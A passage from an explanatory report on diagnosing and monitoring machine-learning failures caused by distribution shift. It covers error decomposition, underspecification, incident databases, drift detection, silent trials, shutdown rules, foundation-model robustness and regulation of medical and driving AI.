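| A hand-written rule | The log shows that the learned part was right, or that the rule fails even with correct inputs |
| Misuse | Someone used the system for a task or in a place that its maker had excluded |
| A deliberate attack | Someone chose or altered the input to cause the error, and similar ordinary inputs do not cause it |

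A failure can have more than one explanation. A driver who uses a driving system designed for motorways on a road with crossing traffic is misusing it and also exposing it to a distribution shift.

A model's inputs alone may not be enough to tell a software fault from a change in conditions. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the recorded activity of many users drops to zero, they may have stopped listening, and more of them will probably leave. But the step that matches users to their listening records may also have failed, and the model will wrongly predict that people who are listening as usual will leave. The model receives the same zeros either way, so engineers need records from the data pipeline to find out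 which happened, such as whether the matching step found an entry for each user.

Assuming the wrong cause can also badly distort an estimate of the damage. Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, without new labels by reweighting old examples to match the new inputs. The estimate was off by an average of 0.01 when users really had become less active, but by 0.16 when the matching had failed. In the second situation, assuming no change would have been more accurate, with an error of 0.09.

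An attack can also look like a shift, because the attacker's input is often unlike anything in the training data. *Five AI Fails (And How We Can Learn From Them)* (2021), from the US research organisation MITRE, describes glasses with patterned frames that defeat face recognition, although a person would easily recognise the wearer. Almost nobody would wear such frames by chance, so a program's error rate on ordinary new faces does not show how vulnerable it is to this attack. Attackers can also plant examples in the training data, and the model may then fail even if the conditions of use match its training.

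### Splitting a rise in error

If none of these rivals explains the failure, investigators can calculate how much of the rise in error came from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in the right answers. Let r_P(x) be the model's average error at input x in the training setting, and r_Q(x) its average error at the same input in use. The overall error is the average of these over the inputs in each setting:

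err(f, P) = Σ P(x) × r_P(x)

err(f, Q) = Σ Q(x) × r_Q(x)

Now add and subtract Σ Q(x) × r_P(x), which is the error the model would have if the inputs changed but the right answers for each input did not. The rise in error is then

err(f, Q) − err(f, P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] × r_P(x) + Σ Q(x) × [r_Q(x) − r_P(x)]

The first sum, the *input effect*, is the change in the average of r_P(x) as the inputs move from P to Q. The second, the *answer effect*, is the average of r_Q(x) − r_P(x) over the inputs in use. Since the model f stays fixed, its error at a given input can change only if the right answers for that input change. The answer effect is therefore zero under pure covariate shift, which changes only the distribution of inputs. Pure concept shift leaves that distribution the same, so it has no input effect.

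Suppose that a hospital trains a program on mostly younger patients and a clinic uses it on mostly older ones:

| | Share in training | Share in use | Error in training setting | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 80% | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Older patients | 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% |

The overall error rises from 8% to 18.2%. The two effects are

input effect = (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20%) − (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%) = 14% − 8% = 6 points

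answer effect = 0.4 × 3 points + 0.6 × 5 points = 4.2 points

which add up to the full rise of 10.2 points.

Estimating the input effect requires labelled examples from the training setting, but only unlabelled inputs from use. The clinic could therefore estimate it before learning any patient's true diagnosis. Estimating the answer effect requires enough correct labels from both settings. With 100 labelled older patients from the clinic, the measured 25% error rate has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so a five-point rise could easily be chance. The examples from the training setting must also be ones the model did not train on, because otherwise the estimate of r_P(x) will be too low and overfitting will look like shift.

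Broad groups can also make the split misleading. If the clinic's older patients are sicker than the hospital's, and sicker patients are harder to diagnose, the inputs have changed within the older group, but the calculation above would count the resulting errors as part of the answer effect. Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave fewer labelled examples in each.

Some populations are harder for any model to predict, so a large input effect does not mean that the model is a poor fit for the new patients. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) illustrates this with a simulation that compares a model fitted to the old population with the best possible predictor for the new one. The best predictor's accuracy also varies with the population. If the best program for the clinic's patients would still get 15% of them wrong, retraining could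 remove at most 3.2 of the 10.2 points.

### Sharing the blame between several changes

The split also depends on which change is calculated first. If the error rates change before the mix of patients does, the answer effect in the example is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 points instead of 4.2, and the input effect is 6.8 instead of 6. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, avoid choosing an order by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages each change's contribution over every possible order. In the example, this gives an input effect of 6.4 points and an answer effect of 3.8.

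The same rule works for more than two changes. Zhang and colleagues start with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, and use it to divide the data into parts such as the distribution of ages and the way vital signs depend on age. They then assign each part a share of the change in performance. The method requires samples from both settings and knowledge of the causal graph. They show why the graph is necessary using a simple model that predicts y from x. A change in what causes x and a change in what causes y can produce the same rise in error, so it is impossible to tell from performance alone which one happened.

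Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts whether patients in intensive care will die, trained on records from four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this rise (29.5%) to the difference in patients' ages. The researchers had created such a difference by removing many older patients from the Midwestern data, so this was partly a check that the method could find a known cause. Adding more older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients available.

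A second test involved detecting tumours in microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. Most of the loss of accuracy at a new hospital came from a change in the images, not in the relation between image and diagnosis. This fits the mammography cases, where a new machine or software version altered the images.

### Comparing only the inputs that both settings share

If the training data contained nobody over 80, r_P(x) is undefined for patients over 80, and nobody can measure how it differs from r_Q(x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by measuring the answer effect only on inputs that are reasonably common in both settings. They define a shared distribution S that gives each input a weight proportional to

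P(x) × Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)]

which is small if the input is rare in either setting. The rise in error then has three parts:

- the change in the average of r_P(x) as inputs move from P to S
- the average of r_Q(x) − r_P(x) over inputs from S
- the change in the average of r_Q(x) as inputs move from S to Q

In the two-group example, S is 64% younger and 36% older patients, and the three parts are 2.4, 3.7 and 4.1 points. The second part is the answer effect, and the other two are input effects with different remedies. If the first part is large, cases the model already found hard have become more common, so giving them more weight in training may help. If the third part is large, the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training, so developers need to collect more of them.

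In practice, inputs have too many features to calculate P(x) and Q(x) directly. Cai and colleagues therefore train a second program to guess which setting an input came from. They treat the inputs it cannot place with confidence as the shared ones, and use its estimated probabilities to calculate the weights.

They tested the method on models that predict from US census records whether a person has a job. One model, trained in West Virginia without education as an input, was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to the answer effect. When they added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia records, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

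In another test, the training data included nobody over 25, and the method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Adding people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely had too many young people, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method can also help explain why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues examined a technique that trains a network to compute similar features for old and new satellite images. The technique reduced the input effect as intended, but the relation between the features and the right answer became less stable, so the network did no better overall than one with ordinary training.

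These tests used stored data, and the researchers created some of the shifts themselves. Cai and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model's poor results at Michigan as a reason to develop such tools. To apply the method there, an investigator would need patient records with known outcomes from both Michigan and the three organisations that supplied Epic's data, with sepsis defined the same way in both sets.

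### How often the right answers change

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied Cai and colleagues' method on a larger scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses tables of data from the US census and traffic measurements. They looked at 169 pairs of settings, such as two states, in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points from one setting to the other. The answer effect accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs. The paper's introduction gives 80% for falls "primarily" due to this effect, without explaining the difference.

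Missing columns are a likely reason for an answer effect. A model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Answer effect made up 89% of that 10.3-point fall. When Liu and colleagues added a column on how well each person speaks English, the fall shrank to 2.1 points. People with the same values in the original columns had different chances of a high income in the two places, partly because they differed in something those columns did not record.

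The type of shift can depend on which variables the model uses. If the model has no column for language skills, a difference in those skills is concept shift, because the same recorded input has a different answer. Adding the column turns much of that difference into covariate shift. A failure can therefore be concept shift even when the world works the same way in the new place, and adding one measurement may be cheaper than collecting thousands of new labels.

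The 87.2% figure covers only pairs of settings in census and traffic data where accuracy fell sharply, so it is not an estimate for machine learning in general. Liu and colleagues expect changes in the right answer for a given input to matter less with images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed to determine that answer. If they are right, investigators have more reason to suspect such changes in a sepsis score or a fraud model than in a program that reads X-rays.

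### Choices that training leaves open

Even a measured effect of shift may not fully explain a failure, because another model with the same test score might not have failed under the same change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models the developers get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that training starts from.

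Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so the number of infected people initially grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

per day. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, the rate is also 0.2. Data from the first weeks fit both pairs equally well, but the forecasts differ greatly. With these invented values, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first forecast and about 5% in the second. More data from the early weeks would make the estimate of the growth rate more precise but would not settle which pair is right.

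D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test images, the classifiers' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

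They repeated the experiment with ten programs for detecting diabetic retinopathy, testing them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The programs' AUCs varied more on these pictures than on the standard test, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of pictures did not explain the difference. Two of the programs gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type.

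Underspecification differs from the shortcut in the pneumonia example. There, the best possible prediction on the training data used the hospital as a clue, so any program that did as well as possible on the standard test would have had the same flaw. Developers can tell the two problems apart by training the same design several times from different random starting points. If every copy fails in the new setting, the training data or the design is probably at fault. If only some copies fail, training did not determine how a copy would behave in that setting. The developers can then pick a better copy, but only if they have test data from the new setting.

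### Tanks, job applicants and a chatbot

Some of the best-known stories about failed machine learning fall short of these standards. The clearest example is the army's tank detector, which supposedly learned to recognize the weather or the time of day instead of tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened. *Detecting Tanks* finds a 1998 version that calls the story possibly apocryphal and sets it in the 1980s. A 1992 version calls it a "legend" and places it in the early days of neural networks, which would be decades earlier. A LessWrong commenter suggested that a report on military data collected at Fort Carson in November 1993 might be the original study, but doubted that it was the actual source of the story. It can't have been, because the story was in circulation by 1992, before the data were collected.

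A better-documented example of the same kind of error comes from a study cited by D'Amour and colleagues, in which a skin cancer program relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict cancer because a doctor had already judged the spot to be dangerous, but a patient who has not yet seen a doctor would not have the marks.

Biased labels are a more likely explanation than distribution shift for the failure of Amazon's recruiting tool. In the usual account, Amazon trained an experimental program on past job applications, most of them from men, and abandoned it after finding that it marked down women's CVs. If the labels reflected earlier decisions that favoured men, the program would have shown the same preference on held-out applications from the same years. Shift could have made the problem worse if more women applied later, but to measure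 its effect, an investigator would need the program's results on both earlier and later applicants and a fair measure of who was suitable.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting abuse. The messages it received were probably very different from its training data, so its inputs had shifted. But in the usual account, people deliberately set out to make it repeat offensive statements, which makes the incident an attack. Some of the posts reportedly came from a feature that repeated whatever a user asked it to say. If that feature was hand-written, it would have produced those posts whatever training data Microsoft had used.

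### Why incident databases cannot give failure rates

Collections of failures are useful for finding cases, but they miss failures that their sources miss. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports that people submit and editors review, so a failure has to attract attention to appear there. MITRE's collection presents five kinds of failure, with about 40 more stories on a website, to teach developers and policymakers, so its examples are not a random sample.

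The expected number of entries for a system is

number of uses × failure rate × chance that a failure is recorded

and a database contains only the result. Suppose that a driving system makes 10 million trips, fails on one in 100,000, and has half of its failures recorded. It will have about 50 entries. A medical program that reads a million scans, fails on one in 1,000, and has 1% of its failures recorded will have about ten. The medical program fails 100 times as often but has a fifth as many entries.

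Trends over time have the same weakness. A rise in entries could mean that systems are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested. Counting the entries that mention distribution shift also can't establish what proportion of failures it causes. Early news reports often repeat the first explanation offered, as with the HP webcam, and few later reports include the labelled data from both settings needed to check it.

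## Checks that can catch a mismatch before harm

Investigators need labelled data from both training and use to explain a failure, but developers and buyers can collect much of it before the system harms anyone. The easiest checks reuse the developer's own test data, while the most demanding continue for as long as the system runs.

### Results for each subgroup

Developers can start by breaking down their test results by age, sex, skin colour or type of scanner. This takes little work if the test data record these details, and it can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in a good average.

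When groups are small, a breakdown by group gives imprecise estimates. If a test set includes 30 women over 75 with cancer and a program finds 85% of the cancers, the standard deviation of that estimate is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 30), or 6.5 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss a real gap of ten points. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one looking different by luck is 64%. But broad groups can hide large differences, such as the one between Black men and Black women in the British police test.

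When a group is missing from the data, developers can try to simulate how its data would differ. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes a program that alters test images and measures how much a model's performance drops. Among other weaknesses, a skin-lesion model did worse under certain lighting changes. The researchers confirmed these weaknesses on a separate set of skin images, where the model's AUC was significantly lower. This method can only find weaknesses to differences that someone has thought to simulate.

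### Testing at other sites

External validation exposes a model to differences that nobody thought of, provided they exist at the outside site. For a fair test, developers should fix the model and its threshold in advance and define the condition it is meant to detect in the same way at every site. *DISCERN* (2026) cites intensive care research in which internal tests overestimated performance elsewhere, and sepsis models did worse on databases other than those used to develop them.

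The main difficulty is obtaining labelled cases. Paleyes and colleagues note that several experts normally label each medical image, which is rarely feasible for large collections. A good result at one outside hospital does not guarantee a good result at another, or at the same hospital after it replaces its scanners.

A buyer without labelled local images may still be able to compare products. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models at a new hospital without using that hospital's labels. The best rank correlation with the models' true order was 0.943, equivalent to swapping two adjacent models in a list of six. Such a ranking can help a buyer choose, but even the best of the six may be too inaccurate to use.

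### Silent trials

A silent trial runs the system on live data at the site that plans to use it and records the outputs without showing them to staff. Unlike a test on stored files from another hospital, it checks how the system works with the site's current machines, software versions and data connections. For example, the silent run of Google's mammography program in London revealed thresholds that no longer suited the images.

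Some faults show up quickly. Suppose human readers call back 5% of women and a program would call back 11%. Among the first 500 women, the program would call back about 55 and the readers about 25. Chance would rarely move the count by more than ten, so the excess would be obvious within days at a busy clinic. Missed cancers take much longer to count, because if eight women in 1,000 have cancer, the first 500 include only about four cases.

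During a silent trial, patients get no benefit from the program, even if it works well. The trial also cannot show how people will respond to the outputs. A silent trial of the gun detector in Baltimore County would have counted false alarms, but it would not have revealed that a principal could overlook a cancellation. Zillow could have recorded the offers its model would make, but not which owners would accept them. If driving software only records what it would have done while a person drives, nobody can observe what its choices would have led to.

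### Limits on where a system may run

A developer can restrict a system to conditions in which it has passed its tests. The Scottish mammography files, for instance, recorded which software version each X-ray machine was running. If Mia had been in use with a rule to reject images from untested versions, it would have stopped reading each machine's images after the upgrade until someone had checked Mia's threshold. Human readers would have had to read them in the meantime.

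Instructions in a manual are weaker than enforced limits because drivers can ignore them, as happened with Tesla's Autosteer at Williston. But an enforced limit works only for conditions the system can identify, such as a software version or a position on a map. The car has to detect smoke or an unexpected flood with its sensors, which is less reliable.

### Monitoring without correct answers

The most direct way to monitor a system is to compare its outputs with the correct answers, but these can arrive late. Leest and colleagues give the example of a loan default, which a bank may learn of only months after lending the money. Engineers therefore often check whether the inputs have changed:

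1. Save a reference sample of inputs from a period when the system worked well.
2. Collect a recent sample of inputs from use.
3. Reduce each input to a few numbers, such as the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, too many to compare reliably with a small sample.
4. Test whether the two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

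One common choice for the last step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(z) be the share of a sample with a value of at most z. The test finds the largest gap between the two samples:

D = the largest value of |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and recent samples by measuring D, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If nothing has changed and each sample has n inputs, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. This limit is 0.19 for samples of 100 and 0.06 for samples of 1,000. If 10% of a program's old scores were above 0.3 and 30% of its recent scores are, D is at least 0.20, just enough to raise an alarm with 100 inputs in each sample. When each input has several numbers, engineers test each number against a stricter limit to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5% or less.

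Another check is to train a second program to distinguish reference inputs from recent ones. Engineers label each input as reference or recent, train the program on half of the data, and measure its accuracy on the other half. If the two samples are the same size and nothing has changed, the program should be right about 50% of the time. With 200 inputs in the second half, an accuracy above about 56% would be unlikely by chance.

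Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared both approaches on small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They created shifts artificially, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing some of the zeros, and counted how often each method detected them:

| Recent pictures | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
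| Training a second program | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Comparing output probabilities was the best method overall, and it is convenient because a deployed model already produces them. With 10,000 pictures, it detected all the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones. It also detected shifts less often when they affected only a tenth of the pictures.

### Missed changes and false alarms

These tests use only the inputs, or outputs the model calculates from them. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of the test results. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore raise an alarm 5% of the time, no matter how many of the model's answers have become wrong.

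Suppose an eye clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, of whom 700 have healthy retinas, 200 have mild damage and 100 have severe damage. A program refers everyone with damage to a specialist, as the guidelines require, and makes no mistakes. The guidelines then change so that the clinic treats mild cases itself. The program still refers 300 patients, but 200 of those referrals are now wrong, an error rate of 20% across all 1,000 patients. No test on the images can detect this kind of change, called concept shift, because the images are the same as before. A doctor who checked 20 random cases against the new guidelines would expect to find four errors.

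The tests can also detect differences that are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues took photographs of 100 objects from all sides, and used one half of each rotation as the reference sample and the other half as the recent sample. The tests detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate on the new views. They also detected a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of a famous collection of handwritten digits, in which the sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set.

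Larger samples reveal smaller differences, so they make harmless alarms more common. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, the limit for D is about 0.006, so a change of one percentage point is enough to set off an alarm. Leest and colleagues report that measures of input change are only weakly correlated with loss of performance.

Labelling a few well-chosen inputs can help show whether the model is getting new inputs wrong. Rabanser and colleagues had the second program pick the inputs it was most confident were new, then compared the model's answers on those with the correct ones. This required only one label for every 100 to 1,000 pictures in the sample.

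### Tests meant to detect only harmful changes

More recent methods try to raise an alarm only when a change makes the model less accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present one called D3M. During training, it produces a range of plausible alternatives for the model's final step. These alternatives should mostly agree on familiar inputs and disagree more on inputs for which the training data do not settle the answer. For each alternative k, D3M calculates

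disagreement(k) = the share of recent inputs on which alternative k and the model give different answers

It compares the largest of these shares with the same figure for many samples of familiar data. In the main tests, it raised an alarm if the new figure was higher than 90% of the familiar figures.

On tissue slides from a new hospital, D3M detected the harmful shift in 89% of trials with 10 images and 99% with 50. It was less reliable on heart disease records, detecting the shift in 38% of trials with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. These results varied widely between runs. Detectron, an earlier method, did better in several of these comparisons, but it needs the original training data and further training after release.

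The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed in the years after its training data ended, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included older people, performance fell and D3M detected the problem. However, D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change. It would also miss the new guidelines at the eye clinic, because the same images would produce the same disagreements.

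Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate that runs every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a sequential test that uses all the error estimates so far and limits the chance of a false alarm. It aims to detect an excessive rise in error as quickly as that limit allows.

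### A rule for switching the system off

Before launch, an operator can decide which measurement will trigger a shutdown and at what level, who can order the shutdown, and what will replace the system. For example, a clinic that screens 1,000 women a week might stop using a program if its weekly call-back rate rises from the usual 5% to more than 8%. Chance variation in the weekly rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance alone would almost never push the rate past that limit.

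The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020, but only after nurses had complained. A preset upper limit on the number of alerts per patient could have prompted the decision sooner. A lower limit is also needed, because a program that suddenly flags too few patients may be missing cases. Neither limit will catch a program that flags the usual number of patients but the wrong ones.

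Switching off a system also has a drawback, because it was presumably getting many cases right. A clinic that has reduced its staff because it relies on the program may have nobody to take over. Leest and colleagues mention switching to a fallback and warning others who use the model's predictions, but the switch works only if the operator has kept the fallback ready.

### Models pretrained on wider data

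Developers might also reduce the mismatch itself by starting from a foundation model, a large network trained on a very broad range of data, and adapting it to a particular task with a smaller set of labelled examples. If the original data includes foggy roads or images from unusual scanners, those conditions will differ less from the model's training.

Tests on ordinary pictures support this idea. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradual changes such as increasing snow, found that more pretraining data improved robustness, and that learning from the images without their labels helped even more. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a model trained this way scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on ObjectNet, a test that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

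Training on wide data may help mainly because the data already include the test conditions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites an experiment with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web. When researchers retrained CLIP on natural photographs alone, its performance in new settings fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection. If wide data does help mainly in this way, it offers less protection against conditions that are rare in it.

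Gaps remain in medicine. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, adapted six foundation models and two conventional networks to adult chest X-rays, then tested them on children's. This table gives average AUCs for five of them, with only the final classification step trained on the adult images:

| Model | Pretraining data | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.79 |
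| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| DINOv2 | Ordinary images, without labels | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary images, with labels | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Every model lost more than 0.10, and BioViL-T did worse than chance on the children's images. Retraining the whole of BioViL-T on the adult images raised its result for children to 0.68, but the same step made MedCLIP slightly worse for them. Age may not explain the entire drop, because radiologists also labelled the two collections differently. An adult image counted as showing a disease if any of three radiologists reported it, while a single radiologist labelled each child's image.

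*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 12 outside datasets. AUC fell by an average of 0.092 for both breast density and radiologists' grades of suspicion. It did not fall for cancer, but the datasets defined cancer differently, and even the best model averaged only 0.72 on the outside datasets. DINOv3, originally trained without mammograms, scored 0.68 on cancer. Further pretraining on a large American collection of mammograms lowered this to 0.63.

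Pretrained models can also pick up shortcuts. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of ten models for tissue slides, in which the source hospital could be identified from the features of nine models with 93% to 99% accuracy. It also cites a study of 20 models, in which those with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69. But performance still dropped between hospitals, even after researchers corrected for differences in staining and in the models' features. Larger models are not always more robust either. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a smaller model that was more robust than larger ones. A buyer still needs to test a pretrained model locally.

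### What regulators require after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many programs that read medical images. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* covers AI-enabled devices from design to maintenance. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, the guidance encourages makers to monitor performance after release for problems such as drift. The draft contains recommendations and is marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as documents the agency will publish "as resources permit". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is also a priority for fiscal 2027.

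Under the FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can describe planned changes in its original application and make them later without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). If an approved plan covered new thresholds, for example, a maker could respond faster when an X-ray machine's software changes.

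For devices that use generative AI, an FDA discussion paper (2026) sets no requirements but describes several options for monitoring in proportion to risk. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists "shadow deployment", another name for a silent trial, among the proposed ways to confirm performance. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That exchange would be risky when the correct answers needed to check a device's outputs arrive late or never, because monitoring inputs alone can miss a serious rise in error.

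A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation on fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuously monitor and report its performance after release. A session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs notes that the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This suits a system that will meet new conditions, since fixed tests cover only the scenes the test designers chose.

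The regulation does not apply to robotaxis in the United States, which is not a party to the underlying agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel proposal for a Global Technical Regulation with similar monitoring duties, but the United States would have to write those into its own law. A manufacturer can also report only what it detects, and Tesla had difficulty identifying crashes.
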